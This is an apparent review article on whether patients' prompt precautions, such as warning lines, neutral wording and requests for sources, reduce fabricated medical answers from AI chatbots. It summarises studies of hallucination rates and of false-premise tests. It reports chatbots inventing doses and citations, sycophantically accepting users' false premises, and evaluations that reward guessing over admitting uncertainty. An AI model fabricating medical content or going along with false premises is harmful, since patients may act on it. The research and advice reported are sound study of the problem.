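# Do Patients' Prompting Precautions Reduce Fabricated Medical Answers from AI Chatbots?

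## What counts as fabricated medical content, and what a user can do about it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They answer health questions fluently but sometimes make things up, such as a dose, a study or a rule about when to stop a tablet. Fabricated content means a medical claim, entity, figure or reference that the model made up, or a made-up detail in the question that the model accepts as real. Researchers more often use the wider term hallucination, for any false or unsupported model output, but they disagree about what it covers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply it to any misleading medical content, which can include advice that was once correct but is now out of date. Fan, Delsad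 and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, apply it only to output that lacks support in the model's training data or in the documents it has been given, and exclude errors caused by stale data or bad reasoning.

Many people are exposed to this. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Looking up symptoms and conditions was the most common use (27% of all adults), but 19% had asked for an explanation of a test result or diagnosis and 16% had asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor. When KFF (2026) asked about regular use in May, 29% of adults consulted AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Of these monthly users, 69% felt confident that they could tell true from false in the chatbot's answers.

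### Four failures

Suppose a woman taking lisinopril for her blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot replies that the two are safe together as long as she takes them nine hours apart. No such rule exists, so this is an invented fact. The chatbot might back the rule with an invented reference, such as a 2021 trial in a well-known journal, complete with authors and page numbers, that nobody ever ran. Or it might link to a real hospital leaflet on ibuprofen that contains nothing about spacing doses. This is an unsupported citation, a real source that does not back the claim attached to it, and it is easy to miss because the link opens and the leaflet looks right.

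Now suppose she asks how soon after her "Harlow kidney test" she can take ibuprofen again. No such test exists. If the chatbot replies "three days", it has accepted a false premise, which is an untrue statement or assumption in the user's question. Patients can introduce false premises by accident when they mishear drug names or misremember what the consultant told them, but most of what researchers know about false premises comes from experiments that deliberately include a made-up detail.

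The boundaries are less clear in real data. A true claim can have an unsupported citation, and invented facts are often close to the correct ones. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, put 160 questions about European heart guidelines to GPT-5.4 and had a practising internist confirm the errors. Of 59 confirmed errors, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, such as by changing "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only six were cases where the model cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain. A patient would be unlikely to notice any of these errors.

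### Why models make things up

The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They attribute hallucinations to two stages of building a model.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. One might expect false output to come from false input, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even if every training sentence were true. They compare writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can double as a sorter for this pile, since one can check which statements it rates as probable. If it sorts badly, it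 must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The last two terms are usually small. Each person, for example, has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that help them tell valid from invalid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can do no better than chance at judging whether a date is right. A rule of thumb derived in a simplified setting is that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, at least a fifth of the model's birthday answers should be wrong.

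By the same logic, a chatbot should be fairly reliable on the usual adult dose of paracetamol but not on an interaction between two rare drugs. In line with this, Fan and colleagues found that models answering short questions about art and research papers declined more often when the painting or paper was wholly fictitious than when it was real but obscure. An obscure item has left some trace in the training data, enough for a model to guess from.

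Later training is supposed to correct this, but it only partly succeeds because most tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 75%.

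That remedy is for developers, and an anecdote from Kalai and colleagues suggests that users may not get the same effect through prompting. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question to one model in May 2025.

### What a user can change

A model receives the user prompt, which is what the person types, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Many chatbots can also search the web and give the model pages to use in writing its answer. The provider controls training, grading and the system prompt, while the patient controls the wording of the question and a few settings.

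A precaution is something a user types or chooses in a chatbot in order to get fewer fabrications. Six come up again and again:

| Precaution | Sample wording or setting | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning line | "My question may contain mistakes. If something in it doesn't exist, or you aren't sure, tell me." | Stop the model from accepting false premises or guessing |
| Neutral wording | "Does ibuprofen affect blood pressure?" instead of "Ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, isn't it?" | Keep false premises out of the question |
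| Asking for sources | "Give a source with a link for each claim." | Tie claims to something the user can open |
| Source restriction | "Use only the NHS and Mayo Clinic websites", or a filter on the search | Keep out bad sources |
| Self-check | "Go through your last answer and correct any errors." | Catch inventions after the fact |
| Asking for confidence | "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" | Show the user which answers to distrust |

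Some papers call the warning line a mitigation prompt. Source restriction can mean either a request in the chat, which the model may or may not follow, or a technical filter that controls which pages the search can reach. Either the model that wrote the answer or another model can do a self-check. A model's stated confidence is the certainty it expresses when asked. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Any of the six precautions can also cause overcorrection, where the precaution makes the model reject or hedge true information. A boost, by contrast, is a short prompt or reminder meant to improve a person's own skill at a task, such as questioning a chatbot.

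Reducing fabrication is also a narrower goal than improving the answer, and a better answer does not guarantee that the patient makes a better decision. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) prints a ChatGPT reply to someone who wrote only that they felt dizzy. The medical content is relevant throughout, but the reply has flaws that a fabrication score would not measure. It mixes self-care tips, reasons to call 911 and possible causes, and it asks the necessary questions only at the very end, where a dizzy person might never get to them.

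### How studies count

The same set of answers can have a fabrication rate of 90% or 13%, depending on what counts as fabricated. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June 2026, with no system prompt and no web search. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one unsupported element. This count treated every reference that their software could not verify as unsupported, even when the database request had failed. When they counted only references for which the databases returned no record, the rate fell to 74.2%. The other 78 answers had been labelled "hallucinated" only because of failed requests.

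They also graded the errors by what a clinician might do as a result:

| Severity | Example | Answers (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: could change treatment | Detailed account of a treatment protocol that does not exist | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational: wastes time or money | Specifications of a non-existent brace | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic: gets in the way of checking | Reference that nobody can find | 420 (84.0%) |

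An answer can fall into more than one row. The models ranged from 73% to 100% on the overall count, but only from 10% to 16% on clinical errors, where the authors could not reliably tell any two models apart. The ranking on the overall count mostly reflected how the models cite. Llama 3.3 gave nearly 11 references per answer and Claude Opus 4.5 gave three, so Llama had many more chances to get one wrong.

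The 13% clinical error rate also deserves some suspicion. Allaf and Ozcan set the severity cutoffs themselves, and when they tried others, the overall rate ranged from about two to eight times the clinical rate. Ranking untraceable references as least severe makes sense for an orthodontist, who has other ways to check an answer, but a patient may have nothing else to go on. In addition, 45 of the 100 questions contained a planted fake. Clinical errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to those questions and 1.8% of answers to the rest. The scoring rules partly create this gap, because an answer could count as containing a fabricated protocol only if the question had a fake in it.

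Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measures severity differently, by weighting words. The score adds points for phrases that could lead to harm if someone acted on them (start or stop a drug, a dose, go or don't go to the emergency room), with more points for more dangerous phrases, and divides the total by a term that grows slowly with the length of the answer. It is easy to compute and needs no doctor. But it ignores whether the advice is correct, so "call an ambulance" earns points even when the patient is having a heart attack and should call one. Doshi acknowledges this and offers the score only as a way to compare models. Doshi tested it with 200 artificial patient questions on a few small, old models, so it is unclear how it would rank the chatbots people use now.

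The unit of counting matters as much as severity. *HalluHard* reports a rate per claim, while the orthodontic audit reports a rate per answer. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models had to label medical terms with codes from SNOMED, a standard clinical catalogue. In one setting, 19% of the codes Claude Sonnet wrote did not exist. When each distinct code was counted only once, the figure was 52%, because the real codes recurred and the invented ones mostly did not. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of reading Indian prescriptions from images, Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 (530 against 600) but more entries overall (1,837 against 1,771), so which model fabricates less depends on whether one is concerned about medications or about all entries.

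The measured rate of fabrication also depends on who or what checks the answers. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers read chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Individual readers caught only about a fifth of the errors that later, more careful review confirmed. Automatic checkers can also flag claims that are not hallucinations. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, only about half of the claims that the checking model flagged were real hallucinations. A low or high rate may therefore reflect errors in the checking rather than the quality of the chatbot.

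### Baseline rates, and what a reduction means

For *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues asked models exam-style questions about medical guidelines, with two follow-ups each, and counted a claim as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or did not support it. Without web search, the rate was 74.0% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode and 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. With search, the rates were 48.8% and 29.2%. These rates are alarming, but Fan and colleagues designed the test to be hard. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family has rates as low as about 1% without search. Every *HalluHard* question already told the model to cite its sources, so its rates are for users who already take that precaution.

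The cardiology study's results, for a newer model, are less worrying. GPT-5.4 answered each question three times from memory, and Masimov and colleagues confirmed at least one hallucination for 39 of the 160 questions, or 24%. This is probably an undercount, since a blind review suggested that about 3% of the claims their checker had accepted were also wrong. On the other hand, they had told the model to be specific and not to hedge, which is nearly the opposite of a warning line.

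Studies of precautions can report the drop in such a rate as an absolute or a relative reduction. If 40 of 100 answers contain fabricated content and a warning line brings this down to 30, the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points and the relative reduction is 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. A drop from 4 in 100 to 3 is also a 25% relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is only one point. A user would then have to type the warning line 100 times, on average, to avoid one bad answer, compared with 10 times in the first case. In *HalluHard*, web search cut the medical rate by 56 points for Claude Opus 4.5 (66% in relative terms) and by 25 points for GPT-5.2 (34%).

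A precaution that reduces one count may also leave another unchanged. If a precaution had removed every untraceable reference from the orthodontic answers, the 89.8% figure would have dropped steeply, but all 65 answers that could have changed someone's treatment might have remained.

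## Three views of what patients should be asked to do

Doctors, health bodies and journalists disagree about how much fabrication patients can prevent. Some want the public to learn the precautions, which are free and take effect at once. Others think precautions achieve too little in ordinary use, so patients should use chatbots only for low-risk questions and take the rest to a clinician. A third group wants AI companies to build the precautions into their chatbots, so that safety does not depend on what a patient types. Few people hold only one of these views, and most published advice mixes them.

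### The advice patients get

O'Reilly's *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots* lists five prompts that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, offers patients. In one, patients begin "I have these symptoms" and ask for common causes and the details that would narrow them down. Another is "Explain this to me in simple words". In the others, patients add their age and circumstances, ask about the benefits and risks of each treatment, and request questions to take to the doctor. Healthdirect, Australia's government-funded health advice service, offers five nearly identical prompts in *Using AI to better understand health information*.

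These prompts are meant to make answers more useful. None includes a request for sources, a self-check or a confidence level, or a warning to the model that the question may be wrong. To guard against errors, both bodies instead advise patients not to rely on AI for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice. Perrone (2026) reports in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that both companies say their chatbots are no substitute for professional care, and suggest using them to explain test results or prepare for appointments.

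Precautions against fabrication come mostly from news outlets and individual doctors. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, Tanatarova (2026) tells Newsweek readers to ask for sources. AARP's *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice*, written for older Americans, gives the same tip, as does an April 2026 article from the news site Mashable that Creative Collaboration reposted as *AI health questions?* (2026). Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?* and the physician Glyn Elwyn's blog post *Your Doctor Is Being Told to Listen* (2026) recommend restricting the chatbot's sources. Bajaj's *Five tips when consulting ‘Dr’ ChatGPT*, published by The New York Times in 2025, gives a wider selection of precautions. HealthDay (2025), a health news service, added a version of the warning line.

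| Precaution | Recommended by | Wording | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning line | HealthDay | Ask for "only clinically validated information" | An experiment with a similar line |
| Neutral wording | Bajaj | "What would you tell a patient who has a bad cough?" | Expert opinion |
| Neutral wording | Mashable | "Consider the cues or information you may be giving the chatbot" | An experiment on biased prompts |
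| Asking for sources | Tanatarova | "DO ask the AI to provide sources" | Expert opinion |
| Source restriction | Consumer Reports | "rely only on information from major medical institutions, government websites" and reputable journals | A study that did not test the tip |
| Self-check | Bajaj | Have the chatbot critique its first answer, then reconcile the two | Expert opinion |
| Asking for confidence | Elwyn | "How sure are you about this?" | None |

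Only two of these tips rest on a relevant experiment. The experiment behind the warning line was done at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line caution cut the rate at which chatbots elaborated on invented medical terms nearly in half. HealthDay turned this into advice to avoid "made-up terms" and ask for clinically validated information. Patients cannot follow the first part, because someone who asks about the "Harlow kidney test" thinks it exists. The second part leaves out the other half of the researchers' instruction to the model, which was to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating.

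The other experiment tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health service. When a prompt mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the chatbot became 11 times more likely to recommend something less than emergency care. This finding concerns the urgency of the advice rather than fabrication. OpenAI told Mashable that the method did not represent how people use ChatGPT, which is over several chats and with follow-up questions.

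Journalists tend to cite studies that show a danger and then recommend a remedy that those studies did not test. AARP cites research in which warmer chatbots were around 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect beliefs. It then passes on a psychiatrist's suggestion to compare the answer with another chatbot's, but gives no evidence that this helps. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the US Food and Drug Administration, tells users to fact-check everything, including links. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the patient.

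Some experts' own findings and warnings give reasons to doubt their tips. Girish Nadkarni, a kidney specialist who co-led the Mount Sinai study, told Mashable that users should first test a chatbot with a known falsehood, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. If it agrees, they should not ask it about their own health. But a model can reject a famous myth and still invent details about an obscure drug. Nadkarni's research also found that chatbots missed more falsehoods when they appeared to come from a doctor's note, which is a harder test than a conspiracy theory. Elwyn warns that AI sounds just as sure when it is wrong, which is a reason to doubt its answer to "How sure are you about this?"

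### Teach the precautions

The argument for teaching patients to use chatbots more safely is that people already ask them about their health and are unlikely to stop. *Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* (Khair, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to write safety guidance for the public, which runs until March 2027. "Ignoring this shift leaves the public to navigate a hazardous information landscape unaided", their colleague Joseph Alderman said in the University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*. This is a harm-reduction argument, which holds that if people are going to do something risky anyway, it is better to show them how to do it more safely.

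Clive Flashman of Patient Safety Learning, a British organisation, reasons the same way. At workshops the organisation ran in October 2026, participants described patients who use chatbots to look up symptoms, write complaints and critique their treatment plans. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) concludes that someone needs to teach the public to use these tools. He concedes that the National Health Service (NHS) has no obvious mandate to do so.

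Patients can be taught without a course. Training takes time, money and staff, so Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, propose a boost instead, a short reminder to ask about the possible consequences of medical options. They randomly assigned 300 people to use one of three chatbots with or without the reminder. The reminder led to better answers, and a chatbot company could easily display it on screen. This supports teaching, but not specifically as a way to prevent fabrication, because the study scored answers on whether they met standards for health information, such as giving benefits and harms in numbers. Even with the reminder, the answers fell short of those standards.

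Precautions also have the advantage that patients can use them today, in any chatbot, without waiting for a company or a legislature to act. Mahmud Omar, lead author of the warning-line study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that "small safeguards can make a big difference". If a line takes five seconds to type, even a modest benefit may justify it, provided it does not cause much overcorrection or make people trust the answer more than they should.

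### Keep chatbots for low-risk questions

In Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare*, Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, sorts patients' questions for chatbots into green, yellow and red. Green questions include "What is hypertension?" and requests to explain a lab report. New symptoms are yellow, and patients should explore them with a chatbot only as a first step before talking to a professional. Red questions include "Should I take this medication?" and whether a treatment plan is right. For these, Rodman says, "I tell my patients, just don't do it". Treatment decisions depend on medical history, clinical judgement and physical examinations, which a chatbot cannot perform however the patient words the prompt.

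Other sources differ on which questions patients should ask. In *What’s the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, the Sydney Health Literacy Lab uses the example of a relative with gout who needs a uric acid test. The lab approves of general questions about gout but not of asking ChatGPT to interpret the blood test, because doctors read such results alongside other information about the patient. Rodman would allow patients to ask for at least an explanation of the report. The disagreement matters because many people already use chatbots for this, as the KFF poll showed. Bajaj's experts saw no strict limits on what people can safely ask, only on what they do with the answer.

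Patients might reduce fabrication by choosing safer questions. The oncologist Adeel Khan told TIME that he prefers patients to ask general questions with "a textbook answer", such as what plasma cells do. If Kalai and colleagues are right, models also fabricate least on these questions. But some general questions, such as one about two rare drugs, may still lead to fabrication.

The main evidence for this view is a 2024 experiment led by the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and had them use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice, such as Google. The models identified the condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. This fell to about a third when participants questioned them. Participants who used a chatbot were no better at judging how urgent the case was than those who chose their own source,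 and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

Adam Mahdi, the lead author, told Perrone that "things fell apart" when real people interacted with the chatbot. Participants left out information it needed and had trouble telling good advice from bad in its replies. The usual precautions, such as asking for sources, would not supply the missing information. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mashable that a patient has "absolutely no ability" to pick out the important facts as an experienced doctor does.

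The experiment measured decisions, not fabrication, used models that are now old, and did not compare people who took precautions with people who did not. That may be why writers use it to support such different conclusions. Flashman uses it to argue for teaching, Consumer Reports cites it just before recommending source restriction, and Wachter concludes from such research that chatbots need a better design.

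One objection to restricting use is that a clinician may not be available. "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it," Wachter told Perrone. He still tells people with symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath to skip the chatbot and get immediate help.

### Build the precautions in

The warning line is popular as a tip for patients, but in the Mount Sinai experiment the researchers added it themselves, and Mount Sinai calls it a "built-in warning prompt". The team praised the line but did not propose leaving it to patients to guard against fabricated answers. Eyal Klang, a senior author, said the result shows chatbots can become safer "only if we take prompt design and built-in safeguards seriously". Nadkarni wanted developers to "engineer tools that can spot dubious input", with human oversight.

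A patient who misheard the name of a test has no reason to suspect a false premise, so has no reason to type a warning about one. A warning in the system prompt covers that patient as well as the cautious one. The same argument applies to other popular tips. Bajaj passes on the line "Ask me any additional questions you need to reason safely", while OpenNotes' *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)* and Rodman both suggest asking the chatbot to interview the user like a doctor. If every patient ought to type such a sentence, the provider could add it once to the system prompt. Wachter expects chatbots to improve a great deal when they become "more doctor-ish" and ask these questions unprompted.

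Some companies are starting to build source restriction into their products, so users don't have to ask for it. In November 2026 Apple launched a study app that answers health questions using only trusted medical research, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). However, a company's description of its sources is not evidence of a lower fabrication rate.

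Providers can also keep testing a safeguard as they update their models, which patients cannot realistically do. Nadkarni argues for such monitoring in ConsultantLive's *Mapping medical misinformation risks in the age of generative AI*. There is room for improvement, as Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that in a later study of nine models and more than a million prompts, the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes and social media posts.

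Several advocates of teaching patients also want built-in safeguards. The AMA has asked federal lawmakers to strengthen them, and its *AI chatbots for health* also tells patients that chatbots can be useful "with the right prompting". In NIHR Birmingham BRC's *World first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*, Alderman's team complains of a "governance vacuum", and it is writing its guide in the meantime. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest showing their reminder to users and also embedding it in the chatbot's hidden instructions, where it would help people who ignore optional guidance. But they worry that full automation could make patients less aware of their own decisions and less involved in them.

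### Where the views part

The most basic dispute is whether each precaution reduces fabrication at all. This matters both for teaching precautions to patients and for building them into chatbots, since an ineffective instruction will not start working in a system prompt. The answer could differ between precautions. For example, a warning line targets false premises, while a request for sources may produce more references, any of which could be invented.

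An effective precaution doesn't help if people leave it out. In the experiment by Rebitschek and colleagues, the median prompt was seven words long, shorter than most warning lines. This could be a reason to teach people to add precautions or a reason not to depend on them to do so. Keeping to low-risk questions has the same problem, because a worried person has to recognise a red-light question and then not ask it.

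Whether people can learn probably depends on the skill. Copying a fixed sentence is easy, but Wachter thinks patients cannot know which symptoms to mention. Sorting questions by risk may fall in between. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested whether a short animation or a set of images could teach people to sort questions this way.

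The last dispute is over who is best placed to act. Patients can start today, but each protects only themselves. Chatbot providers can change every conversation at once, though patients have to trust them to do it well. Public bodies could teach or regulate, but Flashman doubts that teaching is the NHS's job. Leaving precautions to patients may also be unfair, because it may give the most help to those who already get the best answers. In the study by Rebitschek and colleagues, participants without the reminder got better answers if they had more education or more experience with chatbots.

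## Warning the model about errors and wording the question neutrally

Chatbots tend to accept whatever a question takes for granted. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a user whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. Companions have said that doctors do not treat it at that stage, and the user asks what to expect. The chatbot sympathetically describes palliative care but never mentions that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. Even if its description of palliative care is accurate, the family might give up on treatment.

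Zhu and colleagues assembled 585 cancer questions with false premises, had oncologists check them, and put them to several models without any precaution. GPT-4o fully corrected the premise in 5.8% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model, in 27.2%. These models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard, since each was included only if a model had already failed on it. The rates are less telling than the evidence that a model can give good medical answers in general and still be bad at noticing a false premise. Oncologists rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 25 real cancer questions at 4.13 out of 5, well above those of licensed social workers (3.20), yet it corrected only 15.4% of the false premises.

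A chatbot may accept a false premise for two reasons. The model may lack the information to recognize the error, for example because the name of the test never appeared in its training data. Or it may have that information and go along with the user anyway, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and answering the question as asked looks helpful. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. A warning line is meant to address both problems by telling the model that the question may contain errors and that it can point them out. Neutral wording removes the premise from the question, so the model has no false claim to agree with.

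### The Mount Sinai experiments

The study behind HealthDay's tip is still the main test of a warning line. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each case contained one invented lab test, diagnosis, or finding from an examination or scan. The researchers wrote a short and a long version of every case, with the same medical content.

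The researchers gave the vignettes to six models, including GPT-4o, under three conditions, and collected 5,400 answers in total. In the first condition, the models ran on their standard settings. In the second, they added the warning line, telling the model that the information might be inaccurate and that it should acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. In the third, they set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and people often assume that a low setting makes a model less inventive.

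An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). It did not count if the model expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out. From a patient's point of view, that last rule is lenient on the chatbot. If a woman asks about her "Harlow kidney test" and the chatbot discusses kidneys in general without mentioning the test, it has invented nothing, but she still believes the test exists.

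On average, the warning line lowered the hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference.

The same group then repeated the experiment on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). Without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a worse result than GPT-4o's. With a one-line warning, the rate dropped to 7.67%.

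| Model | Without the line | With the line | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Uses of the line per bad answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 22 points | 33% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 points | 57% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 57 points | 88% | 1.7 |

Eyal Klang's remark in the Mount Sinai announcement that the line cut errors "nearly in half" overstates the average reduction, which was a third. GPT-4o also lowers the average error rate. The other five models' average fell from about 69% to about 48%, a relative reduction of 30%.

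These are large effects for one sentence, and the GPT-5 result is the most encouraging. GPT-5 was plausibly no better than its predecessor at spotting invented details unasked, but much better at following an instruction to look for them. If so, the warning should help more with newer models, which generally follow instructions more closely. But GPT-5 may instead have responded to the warning by doubting everything. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every case contained a fabrication, so a model that doubted everything would have received a perfect score.

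Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on another Mount Sinai-led experiment, published in September 2026, which tested reminders of this sort on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models received clinical instructions, some of them unsafe, and chose between harmful and safe actions. Short reminders to verify or escalate lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a 39% reduction, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The experiment measured whether models followed unsafe instructions, so it is not evidence about fabrication, but it does suggest that reminders can help across many models. When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, all ten responses fell into the same category only 80.4% of the time, so a patient who adds a warning and gets a careful answer could still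 get a careless one on asking again.

### Permission to refuse

If sycophancy explains part of the problem, then giving a model permission to disagree should help even without new information. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*. They chose 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name. Their earlier work had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The request makes no sense because the two are the same drug.

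GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 8B, a small model, wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times. The models had the information needed to detect the flaw but mostly did not use it.

Chen and colleagues then told the models that they could reject the request. GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the Llama models behaved much as before. When the researchers also told the models to recall how the brand and generic names relate before answering, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both refused 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason. GPT-4o mini refused 31 and Llama 3 70B refused 46. Llama 3 8B also refused far more often, but 33 of its refusals did not explain what was wrong.

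Few patients ask chatbots for persuasive letters, but Chen and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know that acetaminophen is Tylenol might ask why one is safer than the other. That person could easily give the model permission to refuse. Telling it to recall the relevant fact would be harder, because someone who knew which fact the question got wrong would not have asked it. Chen and colleagues also say that this approach does not scale to the many illogical requests people could make. The 94% refusal rate is therefore better seen as an upper limit, and the 62% that GPT-4o reached with permission alone is closer to what a patient could hope for. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones could perform quite differently.

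### Real patients' false premises

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined questions from real people, who do not usually ask about invented laboratory signs. It selected 1,103 questions posted between 2013 and 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. In each case, the clinician had corrected a false or unsafe assumption instead of answering the question as asked.

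In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red. She thinks there is a splinter in it and asks how best to remove it. She needs someone to examine the toe at once, because infections in diabetic feet can worsen quickly. GPT-5's answer included a warning not to try to remove the splinter if the toe was red or swollen, followed by advice on how to remove it.

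For 100 of the questions, Sambara and colleagues checked whether each answer addressed any of the false assumptions and whether it accommodated them by supplying what the person had asked for. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its answers and accommodated one in 73%, so at least 61 of the 100 answers did both. In three of ten GPT-5 answers that physicians reviewed closely, the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

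They also tried telling the model to identify any false or unsupported assumptions before it answered, which is similar to adding a warning line. For comparison, in another version they gave the model a list of the false assumptions, taken from the clinician's reply. No patient could do that, but the comparison shows how much a model would improve if it spotted every error.

| Model | Addressed: no precaution | Addressed: told to look | Accommodated: no precaution | Accommodated: told to look | Accommodated: given the list |
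|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 73% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 84% | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| Average of three open models | 64% | 60% | 76% | 58% | 43% |

Telling the models to look for false assumptions did not lead them to correct more of those assumptions, but it did make the three open models (Llama 3.3, MedGemma and Qwen 3) less likely to accommodate them. The changes for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were so small that, with only 100 questions, they could easily be due to chance. Even when given the full list of false assumptions, GPT-5 still gave people what they had asked for in 60% of cases.

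This is hard to reconcile with the Mount Sinai rerun, where one line cut the same model's failure rate from 65% to 7.67%. The different wording of the two instructions may explain some of the gap, but the errors also differed in kind. An invented term is a single item that a model can query or leave out, and Mount Sinai counted either as a success. The assumption that a red toe needs tweezers, or that a lump in the armpit is lymphoma, affects the whole question. Correcting it means declining to answer much of what the person asked, and Sambara and colleagues marked an answer down if it corrected the error but then answered the question anyway. Their measure seems more relevant to patients, who are likely to follow the numbered steps and skim the caution above them. A warning line probably helps most when someone has misheard the name of a drug or test, and much less when they have misjudged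 what is wrong with them.

These experiments also don't show whether the line reduces fabrication when the question contains no errors. Someone who asks for the usual dose of a rare drug can still get an invented number, and so far there is only indirect reason to think that a warning about errors in the question would prevent it. The second half of the Mount Sinai line, which asks the model to admit uncertainty, might help, but Omar and colleagues tested the line only as a whole and only on questions with planted errors.

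### The risk of overcorrection

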